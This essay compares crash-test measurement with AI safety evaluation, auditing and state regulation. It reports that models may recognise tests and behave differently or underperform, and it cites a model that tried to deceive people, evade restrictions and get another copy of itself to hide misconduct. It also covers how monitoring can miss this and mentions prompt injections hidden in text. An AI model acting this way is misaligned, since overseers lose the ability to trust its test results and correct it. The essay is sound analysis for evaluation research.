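Unlike a crash test dummy, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then follow rules that it would break in ordinary use, or perform below its ability on a test of dangerous capabilities. Volkswagen's emissions software also behaved differently during tests, but its engineers wrote it to do so, whereas a model could learn this behaviour during training without anyone intending it.

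METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. It did not publish how often this occurred or measure how much it changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell from the report how far to adjust Sol's results. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, including attempts to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

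METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the bad behaviour. It thought OpenAI would therefore probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. This inference is reasonable for a model that misbehaves openly, but weaker for one that hides its behaviour well.

METR recognized the difficulty and wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour. Such models might be safer, or they might have learned to avoid detection. Either could explain Astra's zero percent, and repeating the same test would not show which. The model's written reasoning can provide further evidence. METR had access to Sol's reasoning and praised OpenAI for not training the model to make it look better, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. But METR also concluded that tests before release cannot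 establish whether a model is learning to evade monitoring, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

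## What would AI regulation need in order to have comparable instruments?

The legal limit on a dummy's chest compression depends on earlier work, from an injury scale to engineering drawings. AI regulators have some of the equivalent parts, but these don't yet build on one another. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) compared AI testing with the testing of cars, aircraft and drugs, and concluded that many questions about safety in real use have no valid and reliable evaluations yet.

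| Crash testing | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Injury scale and national crash samples | Reports of critical incidents to state officials | A common scale, minor incidents, and figures for how much people use each model |
| Experiments on cadavers and volunteers | A few trials of what people achieve with a model | A curve relating test scores to harm |
| Tests of one dummy design in several laboratories | Joint exercises by government AI institutes | Reference models with an accepted range of results |
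| Qualification tests | Competence and independence rules for auditors | A practical test of whether an auditor finds known faults |
| Part 572 | Published benchmarks and test software | A procedure fixed in law |

### Counting and grading harm

Researchers have no generally accepted scale for the severity of AI incidents, as they do for injuries. A stolen password, an emptied bank account and a death are hard to rank on one scale. The Abbreviated Injury Scale avoids this difficulty by ranking only threat to life. Regulators could similarly use a separate scale for each kind of harm. A scale for data leaks, for example, might combine the number of people exposed with the sensitivity of the information.

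AI regulation would also need someone to collect cases of harm and failure. Weidinger and colleagues point to medicine, where reports of side effects revealed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. A US database of medical device faults revealed failures related to patients' race, which influenced guidance on whom manufacturers should include in trials and so improved the tests that later products had to pass.

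Illinois will soon collect some data of this kind. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials and to send them assessments of catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Critical incidents alone will probably be too few for statistical analysis. Minor incidents could help, just as Craig and colleagues learned more about the difference between men and women from moderate injuries than from serious ones. Regulators would also need to know how much people use each model, since ten incidents in a million tasks is a lower rate than five in a hundred thousand.

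### Deciding what a test is about

People agree on what a millimetre is but not on what counts as leaking sensitive information. An international network of government AI institutes met this problem when it tested AI agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking ability. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some tasks had no agreed right answer. For example, it was unclear whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it.

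*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI evaluation is a measurement problem like those social scientists face, and that people with different perspectives should take part in debates about its concepts. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas, 2024) divides the work into three steps, adapted from political science. For data leaks, researchers would first define which disclosures count, then turn that definition into instructions for graders, and finally apply the instructions to each record of what an agent did. They would specify the setting and the metric in the same way, because a disclosure that is normal in a hospital may be a leak in a shop.

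Separating the steps helps a critic locate a fault. If two graders disagree about the doctor, the definition may be incomplete. If the definition is clear, the instructions or the graders need work.

Test developers often skip the first step because it takes a lot of thought. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built AI tools to help draft such definitions, along with a worksheet for checking them. A regulator would still have to choose between competing definitions, as side-impact regulators did with rival measures of chest injury.

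A poor definition can also lead a test to count incompetence as safety. In the joint exercise, one model's pass rate on tasks involving sensitive information was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which graded the Farsi results, suspected that the model passed more often because it was worse at following malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text. The institute expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

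### Relating scores to harm

An injury risk function for AI would show how the chance of harm changes with a test score. Suppose a model raised novices' success rate from 5 to 10 percent in a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 435 people in each group, more than five times as many as that trial had. The larger trial would still give only one point on the function, so researchers would have to repeat it with several models with different scores.

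Easier tasks would reduce the numbers, because more people would succeed at them. But researchers would then have to assume that help with the easier steps carries over to the hard ones.

For common harms, field data could help show whether tests predict real outcomes. Fraud, leaks and faulty software probably happen often enough for developers to compare test results with records of actual use, much as Kahane compared crash ratings with deaths. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that works but is often misunderstood by users. A developer that discovered this after release could add a readability test. Such feedback has been unusual, and by December 2023 fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

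Estimates of harm from biological attacks will have to come from experiments with harmless substitutes, because fitting a curve to real attacks would require more of them than anyone would accept. These estimates will remain much less certain than the estimates for broken ribs.

### Comparing laboratories

The joint exercise is the closest equivalent in AI to sending one dummy round several laboratories. Institutes from nine members took part, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and the results for particular models were secondary.

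In the part on fraud and data leaks, two models each used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human graders and two other AI models graded the results. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. The human graders considered the request malicious, but the AI graders classified it as benign.

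This part could provide little evidence about reproducibility between laboratories. Singapore ran the main tests, and the institutes mostly graded different languages, so a low pass rate could reflect either a strict grader or a language in which the models behaved less safely. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grades for English, and extending such checks to every language would help separate these explanations. Each model also attempted each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way from chance alone.

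The cybersecurity part was closer to a true inter-laboratory trial. Institutes from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia ran two openly released models on 119 hacking puzzles, each solved by finding a hidden string of characters. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle with the same tools and settings, then changed one setting at a time.

Most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes, and neither rewording the instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect in the main analysis. But one model was sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Its average score on the easier set of puzzles fell by about 39 percent when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The report's closing recommendations attribute this sensitivity to the other model, which contradicts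 the analysis.

On the easier set, one model also gave inconsistent results on 57 percent of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 49 percent. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts may be a reasonable minimum for puzzles like these.

The institutes also found faults in the test computers that make a model seem less capable than it is. A keyword search found signs of these faults in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this error for four failures in ten attempts.

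Laboratories could find many such faults by using a reference model. Before each evaluation, a laboratory would run a model whose usual results it knew, much like a qualification test for a dummy. If the reference model normally solved two-thirds of the easier puzzles and now solved half, the laboratory would look for a fault before testing anything new. Openly released models suit this purpose because a laboratory can keep an unchanged copy. But a laboratory cannot use a reference model to find a fault in a puzzle that the model never solves, so laboratories would have to replace the reference model as models improved.

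The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a further joint evaluation of agents that leak data when nobody is attacking them. They did so partly because people and AI graders had judged such cases differently.

Larger trials will cost more than AI researchers are used to paying. Weidinger and colleagues note that one run of a broad set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of processor time. Researchers could run older benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours.

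### Who may do the measuring?

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the largest developers of advanced models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law covers conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment".

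The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has obeyed the act and followed its own safety plan. Akerman points out that the law, like securities regulation, does not empower the state to decide which models are good or bad. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer had followed its plan even if the plan was weak. The audit is still useful, because a published plan means little if nobody checks that the developer follows it.

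California has concentrated on auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed two bills together, CIO Dive reported. Senate Bill 813 covers how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits it covers.

The register's independence rules became weaker in one respect as the bill progressed. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking such a job during the audit. It also has a general rule against interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, which may cover some of the same cases.

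These laws qualify auditors by experience, registration and independence, while a laboratory qualifies a dummy by hitting it and measuring its response. Regulators could test auditors in a similar way by giving them models with deliberately planted faults, such as a concealed ability to write malicious software, and recording how many they find. An auditor who missed most of the faults would not be ready to assess a new model, even if independent.

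### Would an AI test be objective in law?

The Sixth Circuit's 1972 definition of an objective test, which requires repeatable results read from instruments, comes from a vehicle safety case, so it does not bind AI regulators. But developers facing fines for exceeding a numerical limit would probably cite it.

They would first argue that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A regulator could respond by limiting the failure rate instead of judging a single answer. For example, if a model does nothing forbidden in about 300 independent attempts, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on that test is below 1 percent. Another laboratory would get differently worded answers but should find a similar rate.

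Human grading is harder to defend under the court's definition. Judge Miller thought the definition was too strict even for cars. He pointed out that FMVSS 208 then included a rollover test in which the dummy had to stay inside the car, and that an inspector would check this by eye. He argued that the majority's wording would invalidate even that requirement.

The hacking puzzles would satisfy the majority, since a computer can check whether the model found the right string. The leakage tasks often would not, because somebody has to decide whether a disclosure was acceptable. A regulator who wanted only objective tests might therefore choose the hacking puzzles, although they measure what a model can do and not whether it behaves safely. Designers can reduce the need for judgment by giving agents tasks whose outcomes software can record, such as whether a password reached the wrong address.

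### Where the comparison breaks down

A crash test uses a real car, with a dummy in place of the victim. An AI evaluation uses the real model in an artificial situation, which stands in for everything that people may later do with it. Weidinger and colleagues stress that developers deliberately make these systems open-ended, so nobody can list all their uses in advance. Cars also crash in many ways, but most crashes load the body in a few directions that engineers can reproduce.

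Regulators can narrow the problem by testing for particular uses, starting with high-risk ones such as medicine and finance. They can also build tests from records of real conversations, which some developers already study. Someone still has to choose which uses to test, and people whose uses are left out will be in much the same position as women were when every dummy in the frontal test represented a man.

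A second difficulty is that AI models change much faster than human bodies. Chest data from 1971 still apply, but by the time researchers publish their tests of a model, a new one may have replaced it. Some relevant facts do change slowly, though, such as how hard it is for a novice to grow a virus. If researchers keep the practical task the same, they can repeat the experiment with a new model and compare the results. Developers can repeat the cheaper tests for every release. Illinois already requires a transparency report before a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

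The relationship between scores and harm may still shift. Two models with the same biology score could give novices very different amounts of practical help, so researchers would have to recalibrate the curve from time to time. Car regulators have also changed what they measure. In Europe, for example, they expanded car safety to include the protection of pedestrians and cyclists.

The third difficulty is that a model may recognize a test. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to know that it was in a simulation. One agent invented a false identity and applied for a US Social Security number, while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. It may have complied because it thought the exercise was harmless, in which case the test made it look less safe than it would be in real use. Researchers usually worry that a model will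 look safer in a test than in real use, and no fixed correction can account for both errors.

More realistic tools would help, since some agents in the exercise failed because a simulated search tool did not accept commands that work on the real website. A model may also recognize a test from oddities like this. Evaluators can also hide tests among ordinary tasks and compare the results with monitoring after release, which should eventually show whether a model behaves well in tests but badly in use. These methods work less well against a model that waits for a rare opportunity, because monitoring may record nothing unusual until the harm has happened.

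### Measure first or regulate first?

The argument for building the instruments before setting limits is that a bad limit can be worse than none. Developers would spend money improving a number that might have little to do with harm, and the public might feel safer than it was. The 1972 ruling supports this argument, and NHTSA published a proper dummy specification within eight months of it.

NHTSA's speed is a poor guide to how quickly AI regulators could get comparable instruments, because NHTSA already had usable dummies and decades of experiments on human bodies. It mainly had to choose a design and specify it in detail. AI researchers still have to do the experiments. If lawmakers waited for them to finish, developers might release several generations of more capable models without any safety duties.

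Illinois has chosen to regulate AI while the measurements are still poor. It requires plans, incident reports and audits, none of which needs a test with a known relationship to harm. Some people would add safety cases, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can combine many kinds of weak evidence, but a regulator has to judge the argument, so two regulators might reach different decisions.

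Judge Miller's dissent supports acting early. He wrote that requiring a finished test device first "puts the cart before the horse", because new testing methods develop only as advancing technology requires them. The majority opinion also offers some support, because it let NHTSA require undeveloped safety technology and expected the agency to reconsider its deadline if development fell behind.

Others reject any numerical limit for general-purpose systems because one score cannot represent so many uses. In the joint exercise, France's institute considered an overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret, because a pass on a malicious task meant that the agent had refused, while a pass on a harmless one could mean that it had finished the job. Supporters of this view can also cite the Sixth Circuit's demand for clearly defined performance goals, which a limit on "general safety" could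 not meet.

But the objection applies mainly to a single overall number. A regulator could instead set separate limits for particular uses, as FMVSS 208 does for parts of the body. One limit could cap how often an agent with access to a bank account obeys a malicious instruction hidden in an email. Fraud of this kind is common enough for researchers to check whether the limit reduces it.

Process duties are the better choice for now if they also produce the missing measurements. Illinois could, for example, ask developers to report minor incidents and the number of tasks their models perform, and to keep test records that another laboratory can regrade. Without such requirements, auditors may spend years confirming that companies followed their plans, and regulators would still not know whether the plans prevented any harm.
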